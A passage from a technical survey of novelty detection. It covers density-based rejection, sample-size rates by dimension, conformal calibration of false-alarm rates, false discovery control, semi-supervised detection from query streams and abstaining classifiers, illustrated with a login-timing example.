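3. Create n artificial inputs. For each one, choose an occupied cell at random, with equal chances for all of them, and then a uniformly random point in that cell.
4. Train a classifier to separate the real examples from the artificial ones. It must output a score, not just a label.
5. Compute the scores of the real examples and set the threshold near their δ-quantile, the value below which a share δ of the scores fall.
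6. Refuse every input outside the occupied cells, and every input inside them whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If P has a flat region, many inputs may have the same score, and a threshold at that score could reject far more than δ. The algorithm therefore adds tiny random noise to the scores before estimating quantiles. It also estimates one quantile slightly below δ and another slightly above it. If the two are equal, many inputs share the threshold score, and the detector accepts them.

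The suggested settings suit very large samples. Suppose a login system has 10,000 examples of two independent, normally distributed timings, measured in standard deviations. The suggested cell side is 0.1, so the densest cells hold about 16 examples each, and about 6.3% of new legitimate inputs fall in empty cells. The detector rejects all of these, so its false-alarm rate already exceeds a limit of 5%. The training scores don't show this problem, because every training example lies in an occupied cell. Doubling the cell side cuts this share of legitimate inputs in empty cells to 1.6%.

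El-Yaniv and Nisenson suggest choosing the smallest cell side that leaves few cells with exactly one example, since many such cells are a sign that much of P lies in cells the sample missed. The gap between δ and the lower quantile also matters, because a large gap leaves less of the budget for refusing low scores. Their example gap, n^(−1/3), is 0.046 for 10,000 examples, which is almost all of a 5% budget. With a million examples, the suggested settings lose 0.6% to empty cells and put the lower quantile at 4%.

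### Why the score follows the density

The algorithm works because the best possible classifier gives denser inputs higher scores. Let u be the constant density of the artificial inputs in the occupied cells, and let the loss for giving an input the score y be ℓ(y) if the input is legitimate and ℓ(−y) if it is artificial. El-Yaniv and Nisenson assume that ℓ is nonnegative, differentiable and convex, is strictly convex for negative y, and has a negative slope at 0. The logistic, exponential and squared losses meet these conditions.

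With equal numbers of real and artificial inputs, the best score at x minimises

p(x) · ℓ(y) + u · ℓ(−y).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

ℓ′(−y) / ℓ′(y) = p(x)/u.

The slope of ℓ is negative at zero and below, and at least one of y and −y is in that range. If p(x) is positive, the equation therefore requires the slopes at both y and −y to be negative. Because ℓ is convex, as y rises the slope at y gets closer to zero or stays the same, while the slope at −y gets steeper or stays the same. At least one of them must change because ℓ is strictly convex on the negative side. The ratio on the left therefore rises strictly with y, so a larger p(x) requires a larger score, and two inputs with the same density get the same score.

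For the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y)), the ratio of slopes is e^y, so the score is ln(p(x)/u). For the squared loss, (1 − y)², the score is (p(x) − u)/(p(x) + u). The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y), does not satisfy the conditions. Without regularisation, the score that minimises its expected value is 1 wherever p(x) > u and −1 wherever p(x) < u, so moving the threshold can't recover any other level set.

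The scores rank inputs by density, so rejecting the lowest-scoring share δ of inputs is low-density rejection. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that the algorithm's output converges to this rule if the classifier converges to the best one and P has a density with no flat region at the threshold. If there is a flat region at the threshold, the limiting rule accepts all of it, and the false-alarm rate falls below δ. Errors in the classifier's ranking affect decisions only when they move inputs across the threshold.

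### The cost of dimension

Consistency doesn't say how many examples a learner needs. Without further assumptions on P the error can fall very slowly, so Scott and Nowak assume that the inputs lie in a unit cube with at least two dimensions and that the density is bounded. They also require a regular boundary: if one cuts the cube into m^d equal cells, the boundary of the minimum-volume set crosses at most a constant times m^(d−1) of them. A learner that builds its set by repeatedly halving the cube along one coordinate at a time then has an expected error of at most a constant times

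(log n / n)^(1/d).

The table gives the number of examples at which this expression falls to 0.1, taking the unknown constant as 1.

| Dimensions | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 650 |
| 3 | 9,100 |
| 5 | 1.4 million |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10^11 |
| 20 | 5.0 × 10^21 |

In ten dimensions, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.05 would take about 1,300 times as many examples. No algorithm can do much better under the same assumptions, because the best achievable rate is n^(−1/d), which differs from this method's rate only by a logarithmic factor.

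Vert and Vert's bound for the one-class machine also worsens with dimension. For the smoothest densities they consider, it falls roughly as n^(−2/(4+3d)), or n^(−1/17) in ten dimensions. Halving the bound then takes about 130,000 times as many examples, though the actual error may fall faster.

Scott and Nowak show that if the density varies with only d′ of the coordinates, where d′ is at least 2, the exponent in their rate becomes 1/d′, and the learner doesn't need to know which coordinates matter. With three relevant coordinates out of ten, the number of examples needed falls from 2.6 × 10^11 to about 9,100. But a coordinate counts as irrelevant only if it is uniformly distributed and independent of the others, so two timings that nearly duplicate each other are both relevant.

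Searching a simpler class of sets also reduces the number of examples needed. For balls in ten dimensions, Scott and Nowak's general bound gives a tolerance of 0.05 with about 2.1 million examples at η = 0.05. The chosen ball is then no larger than the best ball and falls short of the required mass by at most 0.1, whatever P is. However, more data only bring the learner closer to the best ball, which may be far larger than the minimum-volume set if P has several peaks or a curved shape.

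Photographs have thousands of pixel values, so engineers usually pass them through a neural network first and estimate density on the shorter list of features it computes, as Järve and colleagues did. If the network was trained on separate data, the theorems apply to the distribution of the features, with the number of features in place of the number of pixels. The false-alarm rate is the same for the photographs, since refusing 5% of the feature lists from legitimate photographs means refusing 5% of those photographs.

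The detector converges to the smallest region of feature space that contains enough of P's probability, but the corresponding set of photographs need not be the smallest. El-Yaniv and Nisenson's optimality theorem then applies only if the adversary's set satisfies Property A_cont in feature space. The network may also discard the information that makes an input novel, in which case more examples don't help.

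### Comparing detectors without novel inputs

An engineer with no novel inputs to test on can still choose between detectors, or between bandwidths for the same detector, by comparing their mass-volume curves. The curve, described earlier, plots the accepted volume against the accepted share α of P, and a lower curve is better.

For the distribution with peaks at −4 and 4, compare scoring by density with scoring by closeness to zero:

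| Share of P accepted | Volume, scoring by density | Volume, scoring by closeness to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.70 | 8.00 |
| 0.95 | 7.84 | 11.29 |

The curves of two imperfect scores can cross, and then neither score is better at every false-alarm rate. Thomas and colleagues compare curves only near α = 1 − δ, where the detector will operate, and choose the bandwidth with the smallest area under that part of the curve. They estimate the accepted region's volume by drawing uniform random points from a box around the data and counting how many the detector accepts. They estimate the accepted share of P from held-out legitimate examples. Clémençon and Thomas add confidence bands for the curve, which they compute by repeatedly resampling from a smoothed version of the data.

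Estimating a region's volume by counting random points fails in high dimensions. A ball fills 79% of the square that encloses it in two dimensions, but only 0.25% of the enclosing cube in ten dimensions and about 0.0000025% in twenty. Of a million random points in the cube, about 2,500 would land in the ball in ten dimensions and probably none in twenty. Thomas and colleagues therefore advise against measures that rely on this method above about ten dimensions.

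The detector with the smallest area under the whole curve is also the one with the highest AUROC against uniformly distributed novel inputs. Comparing detectors this way therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, just as low-density rejection does.

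## What the false-alarm budget guarantees

An engineer can limit a detector's false-alarm rate by keeping some legitimate examples out of training and using them to set the threshold. This works for any distribution P and any score, even one that is useless for catching novel inputs. Convergence results do not limit the false-alarm rate of a detector trained on one finite sample.

### Calibrating on held-out examples

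Suppose a trained model gives each input a score, with low scores for unusual inputs, as a density estimate does. The engineer computes the scores of n legitimate examples that played no part in training. The conformal p-value of a new input x is

(1 + number of held-out scores no higher than x's) / (n + 1),

and the detector refuses x if this is at most δ. With n = 99 and δ = 0.05, it refuses x if at most four held-out scores are as low as x's.

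The guarantee requires the held-out examples and the new legitimate input to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from P are exchangeable. To prove the guarantee, we pool the new input with the n held-out examples and call a member of the pool extreme if at most δ(n + 1) of the pooled scores, including its own, are no higher than its own. The detector refuses the new input exactly when it is extreme. No extreme member scores higher than the highest-scoring extreme member, so there are at most δ(n + 1) of them. By exchangeability, the new input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 members, so the chance that it is extreme is at most δ.

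The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself. Without it, the detector would refuse x whenever at most 5% of 100 held-out scores were as low as x's. It would then refuse the lowest six of 101 inputs, or 5.9%. No p-value can be below 1/(n + 1), so at δ = 0.05 a detector with fewer than 19 held-out examples refuses nothing.

Engineers can use held-out examples to find problems that don't show up in training scores. With 10,000 examples of two timings, the cells that El-Yaniv and Nisenson suggest left 6.3% of new legitimate inputs in empty cells. About 63 of 999 held-out examples would fall in empty cells and tie for the lowest score. A new input there would have a p-value of about 0.064, so the detector would accept everything. The false-alarm rate would stay within the limit, and the engineer would know to use larger cells.

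### The false-alarm rate of one detector

The limit of δ applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over possible held-out samples as well as new inputs. An operator usually calibrates once and keeps the threshold, and an unlucky held-out sample can set that threshold too high.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses a result of Vovk's to show how much the false-alarm rate varies. If scores are continuous, the share of P that scores below a random legitimate input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The detector's threshold is the k-th lowest held-out score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. Its false-alarm rate is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers and has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. For δ = 0.05, this is Beta(5, 95) with 99 held-out examples and Beta(50, 950) with 999.

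| Held-out examples | Standard deviation of the rate | Chance it exceeds 5% | Chance it exceeds 6% | Chance it exceeds 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.022 | 44% | 28% | 9% |
| 999 | 0.007 | 48% | 8% | under 0.01% |

The standard deviation of the false-alarm rate is roughly 1/√(nδ) as a fraction of δ, so a smaller budget requires more examples for the same relative precision. Even with 999 examples, the standard deviation at δ = 0.01 is 0.003, nearly a third of the budget.

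An operator who wants assurance about a particular detector can use a lower threshold. The rate exceeds δ exactly when fewer than k of the held-out examples fall among the lowest-scoring share δ of P. The number that fall there has a binomial distribution, so the operator can choose the largest k for which

Pr(Binomial(n, δ) ≤ k − 1) ≤ η,

where η is the acceptable chance of exceeding the budget. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves that this condition is sufficient for any scores and also necessary for continuous ones. The same paper connects it to tolerance regions, which statisticians have studied since the 1940s.

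With δ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the condition gives:

| Held-out examples | k | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 999 | 41 | 4.1% |
| 9,999 | 472 | 4.7% |

Leaving part of the budget unused lowers the detection rate. In the earlier example where Q is normal with mean 3, low-density rejection has a detection rate of 85% with the full budget, 83% at a false-alarm rate of 4.1%, and 75% at 2%.

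The binomial condition applies to one threshold chosen in advance. An operator who wants to compare thresholds first can use the adjusted p-values of Bates and colleagues, which are valid at every threshold at once with probability at least 1 − η. In one case with 1,000 held-out examples and η = 0.1, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. If the operator had fixed that threshold in advance, the corresponding upper bound on the false-alarm rate would have been about 0.031.

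### Misses, subgroups and drift

The false-alarm budget does not limit how many novel inputs the detector misses. *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (2025) notes that a set containing every possible value also satisfies the usual coverage condition. Calibration can't prevent a useless score either. If the model gives every input a random score, the calibrated detector refuses 5% of legitimate inputs and 5% of novel ones, just as the coin rule does.

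The budget also doesn't limit the false-alarm rate within each subgroup of legitimate inputs. Vovk describes a method with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. Low-density rejection can produce much larger differences. Suppose 95% of a user's logins come from a desktop and have standard normal timings, while 5% come from a phone and have timings with mean 20 and standard deviation 5. The phone timings are rare and widely scattered, so their density is low. At δ = 0.05, the rule rejects 95% of the phone logins and 0.25% of the desktop ones.

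If the system knows which device the user has, it can compare each login only with held-out logins from the same device. Vovk proves that the average false-alarm rate is then at most δ for each device. But a random sample of 999 held-out logins contains only about 50 from the phone. With exactly 50, the phone's false-alarm rate would average 3.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points.

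This approach can't extend to every exact value of a continuous variable, such as the time of day. In *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) give a short proof of a known impossibility result. Applied to logins, it implies that if a detector's false-alarm rate is at most δ at every exact time, whatever P is, then at any single time that has probability zero, the detector catches at most a share δ of uniformly distributed novel timings. The held-out sample almost certainly contains no login from exactly that time, so legitimate timings there could also be uniform without the data showing it. The false-alarm limit must hold in that case too, so the detector can do no better than the coin rule.

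The guarantee no longer holds if P changes after calibration. Suppose the user's timings were standard normal and the detector accepts those within ±1.96. If the user buys a new keyboard and the mean rises to 1, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 17%. *ConfHit* (2026) cites extensions of conformal p-values that handle some kinds of shift by weighting the held-out examples. To set the weights, the engineer has to know or estimate how much more or less common each kind of legitimate input has become. The engineer could instead recalibrate on live logins, but some of those may come from thieves.

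### When novel inputs are rare

A detector that meets its false-alarm budget exactly can still be wrong in most of its refusals. Suppose δ = 0.01, the detector catches 90% of thieves, and one login in 1,000 comes from a thief. Of 100,000 logins, 100 come from thieves and 99,900 from the user. The detector correctly refuses 90 of the thieves' logins and wrongly refuses 999 of the user's, so only 90 of its 1,089 refusals, about 8%, are correct.

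At the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the refusals to be correct, and to about 0.01% for nine in ten to be correct.

Lowering the false-alarm rate usually lowers the detection rate too. For the normal Q with mean 3, nine in ten refusals by low-density rejection are correct only when the false-alarm rate is down to about 8 in a million. At that rate, it catches 7% of the thieves.

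### Limiting the share of false refusals

If a person has to investigate each refusal, the operator may prefer to limit the share of refusals that are false alarms. Statisticians call this share the false discovery proportion and its average the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995) limits this rate for a batch of m inputs. For a limit of 10%, it finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest p-value is at most 0.1 · j/m, and refuses the j inputs with the smallest p-values. At a fixed threshold of 0.1 · j/m, a batch of m inputs would produce at most 0.1 · j false alarms on average, or a tenth of the j refusals.

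This reasoning is not a proof, because the p-values determine the threshold and all depend on the same held-out sample. An unusual held-out sample can make many of them too small at once. Bates and colleagues show that this dependence can invalidate Fisher's method, which combines the p-values to test whether a batch contains any novel inputs. With three times as many new inputs as held-out examples, the test's false-alarm rate is 20.5% in large samples instead of the nominal 5%. But they also prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates this kind of dependence, so it still keeps the average share of refusals that are false within its limit.

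The two limits protect different people. Under a fixed δ, a legitimate user's average chance of refusal doesn't depend on who else is logging in, but under the procedure it does. Suppose half of 1,000 logins come from thieves with extremely small p-values. At a limit of 10%, the procedure would refuse all 500 thieves and about 5% of the 500 legitimate logins, or about 26. If there were no thieves, every refusal would be false, so the procedure would refuse nobody at least 90% of the time.

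Bates and colleagues tested the procedure on seven data sets with a limit of 20%. They estimated the share of legitimate inputs so that the procedure could use more of that limit. They scored inputs with an isolation forest, which rates an input by how few random splits it takes to separate it from the rest of the data. The table gives averages for five of the data sets, using ordinary and adjusted conformal p-values.

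| Data set | False refusals, ordinary | Novel inputs caught, ordinary | False refusals, adjusted | Novel inputs caught, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 98.1% | 16.3% | 98.0% |
| Credit card | 19.1% | 67.9% | 16.2% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 41.7% | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 17.6% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Cover | 9.9% | 1.2% | 4.4% | 0.6% |

Detection rates range from 1% to 98% under the same false-alarm limit. The extra assurance barely reduces detections on the shuttle data but eliminates three quarters of them on the digits.

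These tests are also easier than many real streams because one input in ten was novel, whereas frauds make up only 0.17% of the full credit-card data set. To refuse one input in 1,000 with a limit of 10%, the procedure needs p-values of at most 0.0001, which require at least 9,999 held-out examples. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) likewise finds that the size of the held-out sample becomes a much tighter constraint when novelties are rare.

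The procedure limits only an average over batches, so the share of refusals that are false may be much higher in a given batch. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) instead gives an upper bound on the actual share in the batch. With a chosen probability such as 90%, the bound holds at every threshold at once, so the operator can look at the results before choosing a threshold. Without ties, the ranks of legitimate inputs among the held-out scores have the same joint distribution for every P and every score, so the method can simulate those ranks with uniform random numbers.

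### The best score for a calibrated detector

Any score keeps the average false-alarm rate within δ, but some scores give smaller accepted regions. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that, if P has a positive density p, scoring inputs by p gives the smallest expected volume among methods whose average false-alarm rate is at most δ for all exchangeable distributions, not only for P. Their theorem concerns prediction sets for a response given covariates. Without covariates, the prediction set is the accepted region of a novelty detector.

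The proof applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to the whole sample. If the possible inputs have finite total volume, the expected volume of the accepted region is proportional to the miss rate against a uniform Q. Take n held-out examples from P and one new input from this Q, and suppose someone reveals the n + 1 values but not which is the new one. The probability that a particular value v is the new one is proportional to the density of Q at v times the product of p over the other values. Since Q is uniform, that probability is proportional to 1/p(v). If the new input were legitimate, all n + 1 values would be equally likely to be the new one. The likelihood ratio is therefore highest for the value with the lowest density, and the best test refuses the new input if its density is among the lowest share δ. (The general theorem uses randomisation to break ties and spend any leftover budget, and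 a separate argument covers infinite volume.)

For example, with n = 19 and δ = 0.05, the detector rejects the new input only if its density is the lowest of all 20.

This result is a finite-sample counterpart of the minimum-volume set. For a standard normal P and δ = 0.05, the best calibrated region has an expected length of about 4.3 with 19 held-out examples and 3.99 with 99, compared with 3.92 for the minimum-volume set. The calibrated region is longer because its false-alarm guarantee must also hold when P is not normal.

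The theorem measures success by volume, so it relies on the same uniform Q and the same choice of coordinates as before, and it adds no new reason to expect low-density rejection to catch novel inputs. It also assumes the engineer can score inputs with the true density. If the density estimate is wrong, calibration still controls false alarms, but the accepted region may be much larger than necessary. When P is unknown, a guarantee of near-minimal volume needs further restrictions. *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (2025), for instance, compares its region only with the best one in a chosen class of sets.

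Tibshirani and colleagues credit earlier versions of the result to Hoff (2023) and to Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Fuzzy Prediction Sets*, and present their own derivation as simpler.

The smallest region may also treat subgroups unequally. When the spread of a measurement depends on its context, scoring by density keeps the accepted region small by refusing more inputs where the spread is large. Dividing each deviation by the local spread brings the false-alarm rates closer together. In the example with two devices, low-density rejection accepts a total length of 6.6 across the desktop and the phone. Refusing 5% of the logins from each device requires accepting a total length of 23.5, so the detector would miss about three and a half times as many uniformly distributed novel inputs.

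## What changes when the learner sees a sample of the queries

Calibration on legitimate examples limits false alarms but provides no information about Q. Once a system is running, its operator also has a record of past queries, such as last month's login attempts, which include the user's own logins and any attempts by thieves. The operator can count how often each typing rhythm occurs without knowing who typed what. If a rhythm occurs more often than the user alone would produce it, some of those attempts probably came from thieves, even if the rhythm is common for that user.

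### Comparing the stream with legitimate examples

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, give the learner a sample from P and an unlabelled sample from the stream of queries. Let π be the share of novel inputs in the stream, which is 1 − γ in the earlier notation, and let s(x) be the stream's density. Then

s(x) = (1 − π) · p(x) + π · q(x), and therefore

s(x)/p(x) = (1 − π) + π · q(x)/p(x).

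If π is positive, the stream-to-P and Q-to-P density ratios rank all inputs in the same order. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test of the stream against P is therefore also the best test of Q against P at the same false-alarm rate. The learner can approximate this test without knowing π by training a classifier to separate the legitimate examples from the stream under a false-alarm limit. This is the same as the earlier training method, except that real queries replace the artificial uniform inputs.

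The result also holds if the learner can choose only from a restricted class of rules. The share of the stream that a rule accepts is

(1 − π) · (1 − false-alarm rate) + π · miss rate.

Among rules with a false-alarm rate of exactly δ, the one that accepts the least of the stream therefore misses the least of Q.

In the five-event example with δ = 1/8, low-density rejection misses every attempt by the repetitive thief, who always produces event 3. Event 3 has probability 1/8 under P, so if 10% of the stream comes from this thief, it makes up 0.9 · 1/8 + 0.1 = 21.25% of the stream. Its ratio s/p is 1.7, while every other event has a ratio of 0.9. The ratio rule therefore rejects event 3 and catches every attempt by the thief, at a false-alarm rate of exactly 1/8.

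Blanchard and colleagues recommend the method especially for detecting novel inputs in regions where P is dense. A single such input looks legitimate, but many of them make the query stream more concentrated in those regions than P is.

### When novel inputs are scarce in the stream

The rule doesn't depend on π, but the amount of data needed to find it does. If the thief makes only 1% of the attempts, the ratio for event 3 is 1.07 and the other ratios are 0.99. In a log of 1,000 attempts, chance alone shifts the estimated ratio for event 1 by about 0.12, so the learner could easily refuse the wrong event. Even if the learner knows P exactly, it takes about 14,000 attempts for the share of event 3 to exceed its legitimate level by three standard errors.

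Blanchard and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a rule accepts at most Δ more of the stream than the best rule does, and its false-alarm rate exceeds δ by at most ε. Its miss rate is then above the best one by at most

(Δ + (1 − π) · ε) / π.

At π = 0.01, an error of a tenth of a percentage point on the stream can raise the share of thieves missed by ten percentage points. For a fixed class of rules, the bound on the extra misses shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample sizes, so if the novel share is ten times smaller, the same bound requires about 100 times as many examples. If the class grows suitably with the data, the method converges to the best rule for any Q. Low-density rejection has no such guarantee because it converges to a level set whatever Q is.

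If π is zero, the learner is trying to separate two samples from the same distribution and can only guess. Blanchard and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that adds a small share e of artificial uniform inputs to the stream. With u for their density, the ratio becomes

(1 − e) · [(1 − π) + π · q(x)/p(x)] + e · u/p(x).

Without novel inputs, only the last term varies, and the rule rejects low-density inputs. When there are many novel inputs, the term in q/p dominates. The hybrid converges in both cases only if e goes to zero more slowly than the estimation error.

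The experiments used 18 two-class data sets, treating one class as legitimate and the other as novel. All the methods estimated densities by averaging normal curves. The table gives AUROCs for five of the data sets. The hybrid in the table adds half as many uniformly distributed inputs as the stream contains.

| Data set | Features | Low density | Ratio, π = 0.5 | Ratio, π = 0.1 | Ratio, π = 0 | Hybrid, π = 0.1 |
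|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 2 | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.891 | 0.540 | 0.919 |
| Thyroid | 5 | 0.985 | 0.966 | 0.786 | 0.590 | 0.906 |
| Waveform | 21 | 0.761 | 0.958 | 0.801 | 0.487 | 0.822 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 0.256 | 0.926 | 0.618 | 0.520 | 0.488 |
| Splice | 60 | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.630 | 0.523 | 0.584 |

On the ionosphere and splice data, low-density rejection does worse than chance because the novel inputs tend to lie where legitimate ones are dense. Using the stream corrects this even at π = 0.1. On the thyroid data, where low density already identifies novel inputs very well, using the stream only adds noise. Over all 18 data sets, the ratio method ranked clearly above low-density rejection at π = 0.5 and clearly below it at π = 0. At π = 0.1, it ranked lower on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a hybrid ranked best. Some of the streams at π =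 0.1 contained fewer than ten novel inputs. The gains were largest on data sets with at least 18 features.

The same comparison shows whether the stream contains novel inputs. If the stream holds significantly more of some region than P does, something other than P must supply the excess, which gives a lower bound on π. In the five-event stream with 10% from the repetitive thief, every event has a ratio of at least 0.9, so at most 90% of the stream can come from P. The lower bound on π is therefore 10%, which is its true value. If the diffuse thief supplies the 10% instead, the lowest ratio is 0.925, because this thief sometimes produces the user's favourite event too. The lower bound is then only 7.5%.

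For continuous inputs, Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper bound on π holds for all distributions. The inputs could all be novel, drawn from a Q that matches P except in one tiny region, and a finite sample of them would probably look just like one from P. A learner may therefore find good evidence that a sample contains novel inputs, but it can't rule them out without further assumptions, even if the sample looks normal.

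### Abstaining to avoid wrong predictions

A sample of the queries also helps systems that refuse inputs because they might mislabel them. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) consider a learner that has n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled test inputs from any distribution Q. An unknown function f from a known class assigns one of two labels to every input, legitimate or not. The learner produces a classifier h and a set of inputs on which it will predict. It tries to limit both the share of Q that it accepts and mislabels and the share of P that it refuses.

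The second rate is the false-alarm rate. Without a limit on it, the learner could avoid all errors by refusing everything. The learner also has to see the test inputs, because otherwise an adversary could find one input that h mislabels and send it repeatedly. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train h to label every training example correctly.
2. Search the class for a classifier c that agrees with h on all training examples but disagrees with it on many accepted test inputs, amounting to more than a share ε of the test set.
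3. If there is such a c, refuse every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Rejectron refuses more than a share ε of the test set in each round, so it runs for fewer than 1/ε rounds. The true function f agrees with h on all training examples, so it is a candidate for c. If h still mislabelled more than a share ε of the test set when the algorithm stopped, f would have qualified in step 2 and the algorithm would have continued. Rejectron also never refuses a training example, so by a standard generalisation argument it refuses few future inputs from P.

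The guarantee depends on d, the VC dimension of the class, or the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With high probability, the refusal rate on P is at most about √(8d · ln(2n)/n), and the error rate on Q is at most twice that. For d = 10 and a million examples, the bounds are 3.4% and 6.8% at 95% confidence. With 10,000 examples, they are 29% and 57%, which are too loose to be of much use. The learner can change ε to trade errors for refusals or the reverse.

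No learner can improve much on the square-root rate in general. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes and distributions the two rates sum to at least a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled queries. In ordinary learning, where Q = P, the error is only about d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose P puts 99% of its mass on one familiar input and spreads the other 1% evenly over 1,000 rare ones, while Q is uniform over the rare ones. Ten of the rare inputs are positive, but the learner knows only that at most ten inputs are positive. After 100,000 labelled examples, about 368 rare inputs have still not appeared. If the learner refuses all of these, it refuses about 0.37% of P. If it labels them all negative, it gets about 0.37% of Q wrong, since three or four of them are positive on average. It can mix the two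 choices but can't do much better than either. Both rates are well above d/n, which is 0.01% here.

The guarantee also holds when an adversary who knows h replaces any number of legitimate test inputs. Rejectron still makes few errors on the altered test set and rejects few of the unaltered inputs. In a first experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on lower-case handwritten letters, then added repeated copies of misclassified letters to the test set in one trial and capital letters in another. A version of Rejectron that chooses what to reject without using labels kept accuracy high and rejected mostly the repeated or capital letters.

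### A fixed price for each refusal

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) removes the limit on refusing inputs from P and instead assigns a loss of c to each refusal on the test set, as in Chow's model. A wrong prediction has a loss of 1. Many classifiers may fit the training labels, and any of them could be the true one. For any proposed refusals, the learner can compute the highest loss that any of these classifiers would imply. It chooses the refusal probabilities that minimize this highest loss, which gives a soft rule.

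Every quantity in this calculation is known to the learner. The expected cost per test input is at most

c · TV(P, Q) + 2d · log₂(3n)/n,

where TV(P, Q) is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. If 10% of the queries fall where P has no mass and the rest are distributed like P, the first term is 0.1c. That is the price of refusing exactly the unfamiliar 10%, although the learner doesn't know which region they come from. With d = 10 and a million examples, the second term is about 0.04%.

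This bound has no square root because refusals on P no longer count. In the example with 1,000 rare inputs, P and Q have a total variation distance of 0.99, so the learner can refuse nearly every query, with a loss of c for each refusal, and still meet the bound.

The total variation distance can also overstate the need to refuse. If P is uniform on [0, 1] and Q is uniform on [0, 1/2], the distance is 1/2. But no input is more than twice as dense under Q as under P, so a classifier's error rate at most doubles. If the classifier is accurate enough, predicting everywhere is better than refusing. Kalai and Kanade give a refined bound that accounts for this.

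### A novel input with a predictable label

These methods aim to refuse inputs whose labels are uncertain, rather than novel inputs as such. Suppose a classifier must label machine temperatures as unsafe above some unknown limit and safe otherwise. The training readings run from 20 to 90 degrees, and the highest safe one is 69 and the lowest unsafe one is 71. A reading of 150 is far outside P, so low-density rejection refuses it. Rejectron accepts it, because every limit that fits the training data labels it unsafe. A reading of 70 may be as common as any other under P, but its label is uncertain, so Rejectron refuses it if enough of the test readings fall between 69 and 71.

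Accepting the reading of 150 is right if the operator only needs the label. It is wrong if such a reading means the sensor has failed. The guarantee doesn't cover that case because it assumes the same labelling rule applies to all queries. The login system has to determine who is typing, so a correct label for the typing rhythm would not help.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) combines avoiding wrong labels and detecting novelty in one objective, with separate penalties for accepting hard inputs and accepting outliers. In a synthetic example, raising the penalty for hard inputs shifts refusals towards the boundaries between classes, and raising the penalty for outliers shifts them towards the outliers.

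### When future queries differ from the sample

The learner moves first in El-Yaniv and Nisenson's game, but in Goldwasser and colleagues' setting the adversary has to submit the test inputs before the learner decides which to refuse. This second order is realistic for a website that checks each day's uploaded images overnight. A login system has to answer each attempt at once, so it can learn only from earlier attempts, and the guarantee covers new attempts only if they come from the same distribution Q.

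A thief can exploit the delay by switching to event 1 once the ratio rule uses its entire false-alarm allowance to reject event 3. The thief then gets in every time, although low-density rejection would have stopped that attack. If the thief can produce either event, neither rule guarantees catching any attempts. A soft rule that rejects each of these two events two thirds of the time has the same false-alarm rate, 1/8, and catches two thirds of the attempts whichever event the thief chooses.

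P can also differ between the examples and the stream, although Blanchard and colleagues assume that legitimate inputs have the same distribution in both. If the stream contains only logins from the user's new keyboard, with a mean timing of 1 instead of 0, the shift counts as evidence of a thief under the ratio rule at δ = 0.05, which refuses every timing above 1.645. The rule turns the user away 26% of the time, compared with 17% for low-density rejection.

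Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proves that unlabelled data can't always show whether a change in the stream comes from novel inputs or from a shift in the legitimate ones. Suppose the tail is the lowest-density 5% of P, and more of the stream now falls there. In one case, 10% of the stream is novel and is distributed exactly like the tail. In the other, the whole stream is legitimate, and the user's habits have shifted to produce the same distribution. The tail makes up 0.9 · 5% + 10% = 14.5% of the stream in both cases.

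The learner sees identical data in both cases, so it has to apply the same rule. To keep false alarms within 5% in the second case, it can refuse at most 5/14.5, or 34%, of the tail, so it catches at most 34% of the novel inputs in the first. A learner with labelled queries could stay within the false-alarm limit in both cases and catch every novel input in the first. An operator could get some labels by phoning users to ask whether they had just logged in.

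### Detectors that learn from their own decisions

Some detectors update themselves as queries arrive. One type adds the most familiar-looking queries to its store of legitimate examples. Another keeps a dictionary of the most novel-looking queries and gives a new input a higher novelty score if it resembles an entry. Neither type gets labels, so one wrong addition can lead to others.

Suppose a dictionary takes in a fixed share of every batch. If a batch contains no novel inputs, the detector still adds its most unusual legitimate ones. Similar legitimate inputs then look more novel and are more likely to enter the dictionary next. Balachandran models this with ρ, the share of the dictionary that is really legitimate, and supposes that the next addition is wrong with probability

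a + b · ρ, up to a maximum of 1.

Here a is the error rate of a clean dictionary and b measures how strongly existing errors breed new ones. The share of errors settles where ρ = a + bρ, which gives

ρ = a/(1 − b)

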